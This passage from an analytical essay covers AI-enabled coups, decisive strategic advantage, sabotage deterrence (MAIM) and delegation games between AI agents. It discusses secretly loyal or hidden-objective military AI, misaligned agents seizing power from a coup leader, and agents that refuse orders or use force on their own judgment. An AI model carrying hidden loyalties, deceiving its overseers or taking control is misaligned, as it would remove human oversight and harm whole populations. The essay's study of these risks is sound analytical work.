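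A better reply is that coups need surprisingly little force. 80,000 Hours, citing the political scientist Erica De Bruin, reports that 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains this with Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their compatriots and to end up on the winning side, so plotters capture the radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope nobody contradicts it. If every unit believes the others have accepted the coup, each has a reason to accept it too, even if most of them preferred the old government.

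"Everyone backs the government" and "everyone backs the plotters" are both Nash equilibria, since no unit gains by changing sides alone. The plotters have to move the army from the first to the second.

Davidson extends this to AI systems. He thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough to seize power if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

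However, the coups in Dahomey and Ghana are poor guides to the United States or France. Soldiers in a mature democracy are loyal to its institutions and, as Forethought points out, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to overturn that expectation. A few robots loyal to the plotter might have to fight a mostly human army, and then numbers would matter again. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the machines succeed because the rest stand still, which human soldiers might not do. The argument from small coups is therefore fairly weak in the early years, when most of the force is still human, but gets stronger as armies automate.

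### Would anyone obey the new ruler?

A group that takes the capital still has to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one, because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed and the soldiers were part of that society.

Agents could make this kind of resistance less effective. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), describe two groups that rulers have depended on. The first is a small coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a revolt. The second is the wider population, which can withhold its labour, spending and military service. They argue that AI could weaken both groups, so that a leader might use loyal systems to carry out decisions directly. Strikes would put little pressure on a leader who no longer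 needed the strikers' labour.

Whether this works depends on timing. Machines that can replace a few battalions might arrive years before machines that can run ports, hospitals and power stations. A ruler who seized power in between would have military force but would still need the people who run them, much like the generals in Ghana. Forethought responds that AI may speed up its own development so much that all these abilities appear at around the same time. That is possible, but it adds another uncertain premise to the argument.

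A sitting president has less need to win new support. Davidson expects such a president to use as little force as possible, since ruling is easier while people still see the government as legitimate. The robots might clear a protest and send everyone home, where today's soldiers would have refused to get involved. No single day would look like a coup, but after a few such episodes it would be clear that nobody could stop the president.

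Courts, legislatures, newspapers and rival companies would presumably resist, and they would have their own agents. Almost everyone would lose if a small group took control, including most people who are powerful now. Davidson replies that the president's opponents could get excellent advice from their agents but could not install them in the government's robots or give them the legal authority of a ministry. The companies that supply the chips and models might be better able to resist, because they can withdraw both. That would not work if the government ran its agents on machines it already had.

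People also have to notice what is happening before they can resist it. According to 80,000 Hours, secrecy inside AI projects, events that move too fast for people to follow, and AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them could all get in the way. Hadshar calls this the least studied part of the problem. The strength of such effects is unknown, and people may be harder to mislead than the argument implies.

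### Agents that refuse

The fourth premise, that agents will obey orders people would refuse, depends on how developers design the agents. Developers could train military agents to refuse unlawful orders. Such agents might be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts, because they would not tire or act out of fear, and their training would cover the whole constitution.

It would be hard to find an army willing to buy a weapon that can refuse orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that even countries with high legal standards would probably balk at such weapons, because armies want machines that carry out their will. Countries that intend to break the law would want them even less. The article also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that only humans can make legal judgments, since only humans can be held responsible for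 the harm. War on the Rocks is more open to the idea. It describes a hypothetical "Thompson drone", named after Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who intervened to stop the My Lai massacre, and discusses whether AI might coach soldiers or even enforce the rules of war.

An army might accept a narrower rule, for example that its weapons never fire on its own citizens, more readily than a general right to refuse. Forethought mentions this possibility but warns that such rules can have dangerous exceptions.

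Deciding what is lawful is hard in the situations that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may each claim the law is on their side. Davidson suggested that agents might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to stop the judges from staging a coup themselves. Filan raised the opposite worry, that agents might follow the law too well. American independence, for example, was illegal under British law. If California tried to secede with wide public support, an automated army would already be disposed to respond in some way, whether or not anybody had thought about what it should do. Davidson agreed that this was a real drawback and had no settled solution.

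Refusal also does little good unless it is widespread. By Davidson's reasoning, a coup would still succeed if nine-tenths of the machines refused to take part but did nothing to stop it. The outcome depends on how the most obedient tenth behaves, or on whether the others would actively defend the constitution. Designers may be more reluctant to build agents that would defend it than agents that only refuse, since the defenders would have to decide for themselves when to use force against their own government.

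### How quickly will armies and ministries automate?

Armies have good reasons to adopt autonomous weapons slowly. The weapons could misidentify targets and kill the wrong people, or an enemy could take control of them. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Even that would be a long way from an army without soldiers. The wider economy may take longer still. In a survey of AI researchers cited in the same profile, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated until 2116. The gap of nearly seventy years may partly reflect how the researchers understood the two questions, but it suggests that many of them expect adoption to lag far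 behind ability.

Forethought replies that fear of a rival could overcome this caution. If millions of AI researchers are inventing new weapons, an army that waits for years of testing may fall hopelessly behind, and ministers can easily dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. Wars and emergencies also weaken scrutiny. This is plausible, but competition also gives commanders a reason to want weapons that cannot be turned against them.

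Slow adoption by the army would do less to protect a country from a takeover through civilian offices. A tax authority or an electoral commission can replace staff with agents without buying robots. The human safeguard in these offices is that officials can interpret an order narrowly, delay it or tell a journalist about it. A government could lose much of this safeguard while trying to cut costs.

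### Could the coup leader lose power to the agents?

A coup leader who relies on AI agents takes the risk that they have goals of their own. People who worry about an AI takeover disagree about whether a human coup would make one more or less likely.

Davidson said that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if rule by a human usurper were only a tenth as bad as rule by misaligned AI. Some readers of the coup report replied that, on those numbers, a coup might be the lesser evil, because it could end the race between companies that makes an AI takeover more likely. They argued that if the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%, a human coup that reliably prevented it would reduce the expected loss.

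The word "reliably" carries most of that argument. Count a takeover by misaligned AI as a loss of 1, rule by a human usurper as a loss of 0.1, and neither as 0. Let p be the chance that misaligned AI takes over if there is no coup, and r the chance that it ends up in charge if there is one. The expected loss is p without the coup and r + 0.1(1 − r) with it. The two are equal when

r = (p − 0.1) / 0.9

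If the background risk p is 20%, r is about 11%, so even someone who accepts the readers' numbers should oppose the coup if it carries more than about an 11% chance of leaving misaligned AI in charge.

There is reason to expect r to be high. The leader has to give the agents control of force and can't easily use people to supervise them, because most people would oppose the project. A defender of the report added that if the agents seize a country and then obediently hand it to their controller, they were probably well aligned, and a takeover by AI was unlikely anyway. Human coups would then succeed mostly in the cases where there was the least risk of an AI takeover for them to prevent.

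Critics replied that misaligned agents might keep the human leader in place for as long as a figurehead was convenient, so their obedience on the day of the coup would be weak evidence that they were aligned. But that possibility raises r, which counts against the idea that a coup offers protection. A race with other countries could also continue unless the coup leader's country was far ahead. None of these probabilities comes from data. Still, the claim that a human coup would make the world safer from AI depends on several favourable assumptions all being true, and a leader desperate enough to attempt a coup would be an unreliable supervisor of AI agents.

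Fear of the agents might also deter plotters. Filan suggested that a company able to give its AI a hidden loyalty should wonder whether the AI already had another one. Davidson only partly agreed, arguing that a company that had tested its model and decided to sell it would already have accepted some risk of misalignment. He added that a loyalty the company trained in deliberately would be much easier to achieve than one the model had to hide without help. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to deploy the AI in the army faster than planned, and that a company with serious doubts about its model might hold back.

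### Evidence and estimates

No AI-enabled coup has taken place, and no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. The first two premises have the best evidence, since the history of coups repeatedly shows that their outcome depends on whether other people cooperate. The evidence for the rest is more indirect. Experiments show that developers can train models with concealed objectives, but not that such objectives would survive a determined audit. A UK government study found AI models more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats, but persuading a general to commit treason is much harder.

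Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot, but neither side in it was attempting a coup.

When Filan asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a couple of the necessary steps are each less likely than not, since someone in a position to seize power has to decide to do something egregious and the attempt has to work technically. He suggested 40% for each step, which multiplies to 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a president and a company offer separate routes to a coup. Using 30% for each step would give 9%, and using 50% would give 25%.

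## Could one faction pull permanently ahead of its rivals?

A small group that took over one country would still face every other country and the agents those countries control. To overcome them all, it would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Being stronger than its strongest rival would not be enough, because the others could combine against it.

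Having such an advantage is different from using it. One possible result of using it is what Bostrom had already called a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could create one by using its technology to stop others from catching up. Some later writers define the advantage itself as permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading country might reassure its rivals, requires the holder to be able to get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely.

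History has examples of large leads, but it is hard to say which were decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in that period. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The group also argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics pointed out that the conquests also depended heavily on epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, answered that an AI trying to take over would look for local allies too.

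### AI that improves AI

The most discussed cause of a lasting lead is AI that does AI research. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, so the faction that starts this loop first may keep increasing its lead over the others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion" and reserves the term for fully autonomous research, which excludes research that people do with AI assistants today.

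In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why the change could be abrupt. Worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. When they wrote, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run added perhaps another factor of three. While AI does only a small part of the research, its growth hardly affects the total, but once it can replace human researchers, total research effort grows as fast as AI research effort does.

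Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing more AI research, but does not yet show a runaway loop. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions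 rejected both results.

Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This rate should be climbing if AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, but so far it has stayed fairly steady. It could still climb later, since automating research may do little to speed it up until no essential step depends on people.

### The arithmetic of a growing lead

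A lead can also widen without any secret breakthrough, if large factions grow faster than small ones. Suppose that factions A and B start with outputs of 1 and 0.8. If growth is proportional to size, then

dY/dt = gY, which gives Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt).

Both outputs contain the same factor e^(gt), which cancels in their ratio, so A remains 1.25 times as large as B however long they grow. Most national economies have grown roughly this way in recent history.

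Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of size, with a constant k of 0.1 a year:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

The percentage growth rate is now kY, so it rises with size. A starts at 10% a year and B at 8%, and both speed up as they grow.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
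| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

With these numbers the two formulas simplify to 10/(10 − t) for A and 10/(12.5 − t) for B. B therefore follows the same path as A, two and a half years later. Because the path keeps getting steeper, that fixed delay produces a growing difference in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar result from a gentler curve, e^(t²), on which output stays finite at every date. If the leader is one unit of time ahead, it is about 20 times as large as the follower at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2.

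Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* describes a mechanism for accelerating growth that may fit much of human history, in which a larger economy can innovate more and so may double faster. Forethought adds that if machines can do all human work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

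The model fails near year ten because the denominator in A's formula reaches zero and A's output becomes infinite, which is impossible in a real economy. Factories take time to build, and sunlight and copper are limited, so growth has to slow down before year ten. If it slows early, while A is only 1.5 times as large as B, the model gives no reason to expect domination.

Slowing growth also helps B catch up. If both factions eventually reach the same ceiling, B gets there two and a half years after A, and the ratio between them falls back to one. In this model, even a 26-fold lead is temporary unless A uses it to change what B can do or own.

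### Seizing what nobody owns

A faction could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that have no owner yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could put solar farms on the high seas or in space, buy up sites and minerals before others see their value, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. The largest unclaimed resource is the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth, so a faction that collected the rest would have far more energy than everyone on the planet combined.

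It is less clear that a leader could take a bigger share of the resources in space than it already has of the world economy. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, particularly if the others see what is at stake. Forethought leaves open whether space is winner-takes-all, but points out that a proportional division could also be harmful. A country might reach 90% of world output because it is temporarily ahead in technology. If countries then claimed resources in proportion to output, it would still own 90% of them after the others had copied its technology.

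This argument depends on rivals respecting the claims. A solar farm in orbit is large and fragile, so the leader would need to be able to defend it for as long as it wanted the income.

### What closes the gap

Most technological leads have been short because competitors copy the leader. A developer that sells access to a model lets competitors train their own models on its answers. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI presented its o1 model in 2024, it showed a graph of performance improving as the model used more computation while answering. Forethought notes that this graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

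Open-weight models give a rough measure of how fast followers can copy a leader. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If B is four months behind A in the growth model, A is only 1.33 times as large at year nine, and the ratio does not reach 3.5 until about seven weeks before year ten. But the estimate can cover only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that a developer keeps for itself, as Anthropic initially did with Claude Mythos. Even with an equally good model, a follower still needs the chips to run as many copies.

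A lead of a few months might be enough if progress became much faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. He cited naval history, in which one ship of a new type could often beat an entire older fleet. If AI made history run 10 to 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be equivalent to those thirty years. In that case, he put the chance that a single project would get such an advantage at 30% or more. Today's open-weight lag of four months (about 0.33 years) would be just long enough at the fastest speed in that range and far too short at the slowest.

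Kokotajlo also explained how one project could stay ahead while producing fewer ideas than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use every public idea plus the ones it keeps secret. Suppose that each year the world publishes 100 ideas, the leader keeps 10 more secret, and the runner-up keeps 8. After one year the leader has 110 ideas and the runner-up has 108. After five years they have 550 and 540, so the gap has grown from 2 to 10, but the leader still has less than 2% more ideas. Secrecy alone therefore gives the leader a fairly small advantage. It becomes decisive only if more ideas speed up research, which then produces still more ideas, or if a few secret ideas matter far more than the others.

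Secrets might also leak less in future. Kokotajlo expected spies to work at roughly their present speed even if research accelerated, so less would leak for each step of progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AIs replace the researchers, nobody with important knowledge is left to bribe or hire away, and that a project that is further along should also be better at stopping hackers. This is plausible for research methods but less convincing for model weights, since the theft of a single file could undo months of secrecy.

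The designs of physical products are harder to keep secret, because a buyer can take a robot apart. The products may also be made outside the leader's country. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete for customers abroad, and much of the world's factory space and manual labour is outside the United States. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to China.

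Copying doesn't help everyone equally, though. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, average income in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but Mali has not caught up in the two centuries since. The countries that caught up quickly, such as Japan and South Korea, had the skills and institutions to use what they copied.

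Research and industry also depend on laboratories, power stations and mines, which software cannot quickly replace. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, thinking supplies 70% of the input to research and physical equipment supplies the other 30%. On their other assumptions, making technology advance ten times faster would take about 22 times as much thinking if equipment did not matter, and about 80 times as much if it did matter but the amount of it stayed fixed. Since AI effort may grow by far more than 80 times, they conclude that physical limits will delay the acceleration without preventing it. However, they assume that more thinking can always make up for less equipment, which is not true of work such as a drug trial that has to run for two years regardless of how many researchers there are.

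The biggest obstacle for a single company is building up physical capital. A Forethought essay considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and wants more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company starts with $1 trillion and doubles it every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. The essay treats a doubling time of about one year as more realistic soon after AI matches people. Nine doublings would then take nine years, and the monopoly would almost certainly have ended by then. Its author later decided that he had assumed too weak an AI and that faster doubling was more plausible than he had first said. Even then, the company could succeed only if its government didn't step in.

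80,000 Hours also says an intelligence explosion might end early. The leader would then have better software for a while, but not for long enough to build factories and weapons with it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could try to stop a faction before it pulls permanently ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its premise is that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI able to overturn the nuclear balance. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure Moscow or Beijing, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and finally to bombs or missiles. If every state knows that its own project is vulnerable to such attacks, none can expect to win by racing.

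Sabotage is feasible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage more orderly by telling each other which activities they would not tolerate, above all a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, and how they would respond. Over time, inspections of data centres could replace some spying.

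The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why retaliation would not restrain a race to build human-level AI. In its nuclear comparison, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

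where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the strike. Take I as 1 and D as 100. If π is 0.5, the prize has to be worth 102, but if π is 0.1 it has to be worth 910. When the enemy's weapons are almost sure to survive, no realistic prize is large enough, and waiting is safe.

In the model of the AI race, the loser has no second strike. If the leader's AI works as intended, the leader dominates the follower in every field, and if the leader loses control of it, the follower is ruined too. Waiting is no longer safe, so each side has a reason to hurry. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to restore restraint by having the follower make its threat earlier, while it can still act.

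Critics doubt that the threat would be strong enough. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and colleagues argue that a state that halts its project loses the project, and that a state whose project suffers sabotage loses the same thing. It may as well try. This objection can be put as an inequality. Let V be the value of success, q the chance that the project survives sabotage, and C whatever the state loses by trying and failing that it would have kept by not trying. The state should try if

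qV > (1 − q)C

If a faction loses nothing when its project fails (C = 0), as Rehman and colleagues more or less assume, any chance of success makes the project worth trying. If success is worth 100 and one project in ten survives, the threat deters factions only when C is above about 11.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that C is well above zero. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would face a heavier penalty each time it ignored a warning. They add that MAIM would be worth having even if it only slowed the race or pushed developers away from the riskiest methods. This answer is reasonable for a state that weighs the consequences calmly, but weaker for one that believes its rival is about to win. Such a state may value success, or fear defeat, so much that no credible C is large enough to deter it.

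Another dispute is about timing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could carry the first state to superintelligence and leave the others far behind. David Abecassis raises nearly the opposite objection, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Both answers can be true only if the recursion is fast enough to create an overwhelming lead but slow enough for foreign intelligence services to detect it, for ministers to agree on a response and for the sabotage to work. Nobody knows whether a recursion, if one happens, will fall within that range.

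Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can't easily observe each other's progress, and Rehman and colleagues fear attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, saying that states would be tempted to attack with or without their proposal. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone can see when a power grid fails, whereas outsiders may not notice when AIs begin to run their own research.

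Sabotage could also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert methods, only the threat of missiles would remain, leaving states in a dangerously unstable position. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to treat such hardening as a provocation and avoid it. But better security is also a sensible way to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model.

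A leader could try to make rivals less afraid instead. Rivals fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten their survival as states. The paper's proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs a model's behaviour, and using hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities. Rivals would need some way to check such measures, because the leading government could later remove the clause from the specification.

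### Alliances of the weaker and mergers of the strong

In the growth model, an alliance that pools its economies counts as one larger economy. If B, at 0.8, joins a third faction at 0.4, the pair starts at 1.2 and grows faster than A from the first day. Forethought applies the same reasoning to the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. It could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries, since the bloc would start with three-quarters.

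A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. The United States might get there alone. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together wouldn't need this growth, because they already produce more than half. Forethought therefore thinks the most likely version of this scenario is a democratic bloc that extends today's export controls on chips and shuts out authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it got ahead.

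Breaking off trade would be expensive for both sides, since no country makes advanced chips alone. In the essay's scenario, a sudden split cuts everyone's output to a third. The leading bloc would keep its share of the total, and if economies were doubling every year, its output would recover fairly soon. But voters and companies would have to accept the loss in the meantime, and companies would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

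Members of an alliance also have to worry that their partners will turn on them after it wins. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may prefer not to form the alliance. A shared ideology might hold them together. A single government might also prevent its own territory from splitting, which is one reason a large country may be more dangerous in this respect than a large alliance.

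Alliances between AI projects may be harder to form than trade blocs. Kokotajlo argues that research progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, and that a coalition that shared its work would amount to one more project that might gain a decisive advantage. Leading projects can also combine, as in a fictional future described by 80,000 Hours. In it, the American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under one secret council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. It later merges with a competitor, which gives the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI and leaves everyone outside the council with one supplier instead of several.

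### Three to five winners

Most people could lose their influence even if no single faction gains a decisive strategic advantage, because a small group may have one jointly. Kokotajlo gives the example of the great powers around 1910. In his view, any of them could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. They kept each other in check for generations but still divided most of the world among themselves.

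In the growth model, the leading factions can stay level with one another while a smaller one falls far behind. Suppose that four factions each start with an output of 1 and a fifth starts with 0.1. By year nine each of the four has reached 10, so none has gained on the others, and an observer who watched only them would see healthy competition throughout. The small faction has grown only to about 0.11, so each of the large ones has gone from 10 times its size to 91 times.

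Such a group is stable only under fairly special conditions. In the model, any difference between the four widens as they grow, so they stay level only if something keeps narrowing the gaps, such as spying on each other, hiring each other's staff or joining forces against whichever is ahead. These forces must also not help outsiders catch up. Leaders might copy one another within months because they have the chips and engineers to use what they steal, while a poorer country that obtained the same AI model could run only a few thousand copies.

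Sabotage could have a similar effect. Only a few states can credibly threaten another country's data centres, so a working system of deterrence would give each of them a veto over the others' most dangerous projects. Countries such as Brazil and Kenya would have no veto. They might be safer because no single power could dominate the world, but their safety would depend on the large powers remaining rivals.

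## Why can loyal agents of rival controllers fail to cooperate?

Rival factions that remain roughly equal in power still have to share markets, computer networks and disputed territory, and their agents will do much of the bargaining. Even agents that want exactly what their controllers want may waste gains they could have shared, as A and B did in the earlier game about promises not to break into each other's computers.

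### Two cars and two roads

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study delegation games in which only the agents act. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront road.

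| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Assume for now that each passenger wants what the car wants. If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. Car 1 does better on the autobahn either way, and the same is true for car 2, so both take it and each get 3, though they would have averaged 4 by splitting up.

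In the promise game, both sides gained from cooperation, but here the car that moves to the beachfront drops from 3 to 2, so it has a good reason to refuse. The other car gains 3, so it could pay its partner between 1 and 3 and leave both better off. They could also take turns, which would give each an average of 4. Both solutions require assurance that the car on the autobahn will pay, or will take the beachfront next time. Contracts or mediators might provide that assurance.

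Using the same software in both cars would not solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the other will probably make the same choice. That argument works in the promise game. But two cars that always make the same choice get 3 each on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront, so they would still take the autobahn. If each car independently chose at random, taking the autobahn 80% of the time, they would average 3.2 each, which is the best that identical cars can do without communicating.

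Loyalty can make a large difference when the passengers prefer different roads. In the original example, the first passenger prefers the beachfront, but the car doesn't act on that preference. Both cars take the autobahn, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the cars were loyal, the first would take the beachfront, the second would stay on the autobahn, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. The cars don't need an agreement, because neither passenger does worse on their preferred road, whatever the other car does. Loyalty doubles the average in this case, but adds nothing when both passengers want the autobahn.

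### Separating loyalty from cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures that run from 0 to 1. Two concern a single agent and its controller, and two concern the agents as a group. They first put all payoffs on a common scale, since doubling every number in a table would not change what anyone wants. For a payoff function u, they subtract a central value c and divide by the size of what remains:

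v = (u − c) / size(u − c)

There are several ways to measure size. The worked example uses the largest entry, ignoring its sign.

Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's rescaled payoffs v with its controller's, v̂:

IA = 1 − ½ size(v̂ − v)

IA is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. In the original example, the first car and its passenger disagree most about the outcome in which that car has the beachfront to itself. The rescaled payoffs there are −1/3 for the car and 1 for the passenger, a gap of 4/3, so the car's IA is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The second car's IA is 5/6.

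Individual capability (IC) is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of its attainable payoff range that an agent misses, given what the others do. When car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1 can get a payoff from 2 to 3. If it averages 2.7, it misses 0.3 of that range and its IC is 0.7.

Collective alignment (CA) measures how far the agents agree with each other. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's average payoff, whose rescaled payoffs are μ:

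CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σm) size(μ − vᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the size of agent i's payoffs before rescaling, so agents with more at stake get more weight. The two cars have a CA of 1/3.

Collective capability (CC) measures how well the agents overcome their differences. Let W be the best average they could reach, E the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and E′ the worst average that agents with the given ε might settle on. CC is the number δ for which the agents are sure to average at least

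E′ + δ(W − E)

For two cars that never misjudge their own interests, E and E′ are both 3 and W is 4. CC is 0 if both take the autobahn and 1 if they take turns.

### The theorem and its tests

The paper's main theorem limits how much the controllers can lose, compared with the best average open to them:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − E′) + (1 − CC)(W − E)] + R

Here n is the number of controllers, m̂ᵢ is the size of controller i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The last column applies the formula to the version in which the passengers and cars agree.

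| Part of the formula | What it represents | Loyal cars |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents that want something other than their controllers do | 0 |
| E − E′ | Agents that misjudge their own best choice | 0 |
| (1 − CC)(W − E) | Gains the agents could reach together but don't | 1 |
| r | The rate for converting agents' payoffs into controllers' payoffs | 1 |
| R | Agents that trade one controller's interests against another's at the wrong rate | 0 |

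The limit is therefore 1, which equals the passengers' loss from averaging 3 instead of 4. The failure to cooperate causes all of this loss.

Collective alignment limits how good the best outcome can be, although it is not a separate term in this formula. Each car's ideal is 6, but no choice of roads gives both of them 6, and the best average is 4. A companion result shows that the gap between the ideal and the best average is at most (K Σmᵢ / n)(1 − CA). With K = 1 and each mᵢ equal to 3, this bound is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the actual gap.

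Agents can also get a bad result when their interests almost coincide. The paper uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Both want the sums to be high, so their interests are almost identical when the bonus is small. But each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so perfectly rational players undercut each other until both name the lowest sum allowed. As the number of possible sums grows, CA approaches 1 and the players' loss approaches everything they could have had.

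Sourbut and colleagues also ran tests with random games of about ten outcomes each. They fixed three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games at each step. The controllers' average payoff rose as any of the measures increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became looser.

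No AI system played these games. The researchers calculated which outcomes fitted each level of capability and averaged the payoffs, so the tests support the mathematics but are not evidence about real agents. They had to leave out strategies that involve chance because no available software could find all the relevant equilibria in large games. In a separate test on 100 random games, an observer could estimate alignment from samples of play much more easily than capability. Estimating capability required seeing the agents act both alone and together, which a regulator may rarely be able to arrange.

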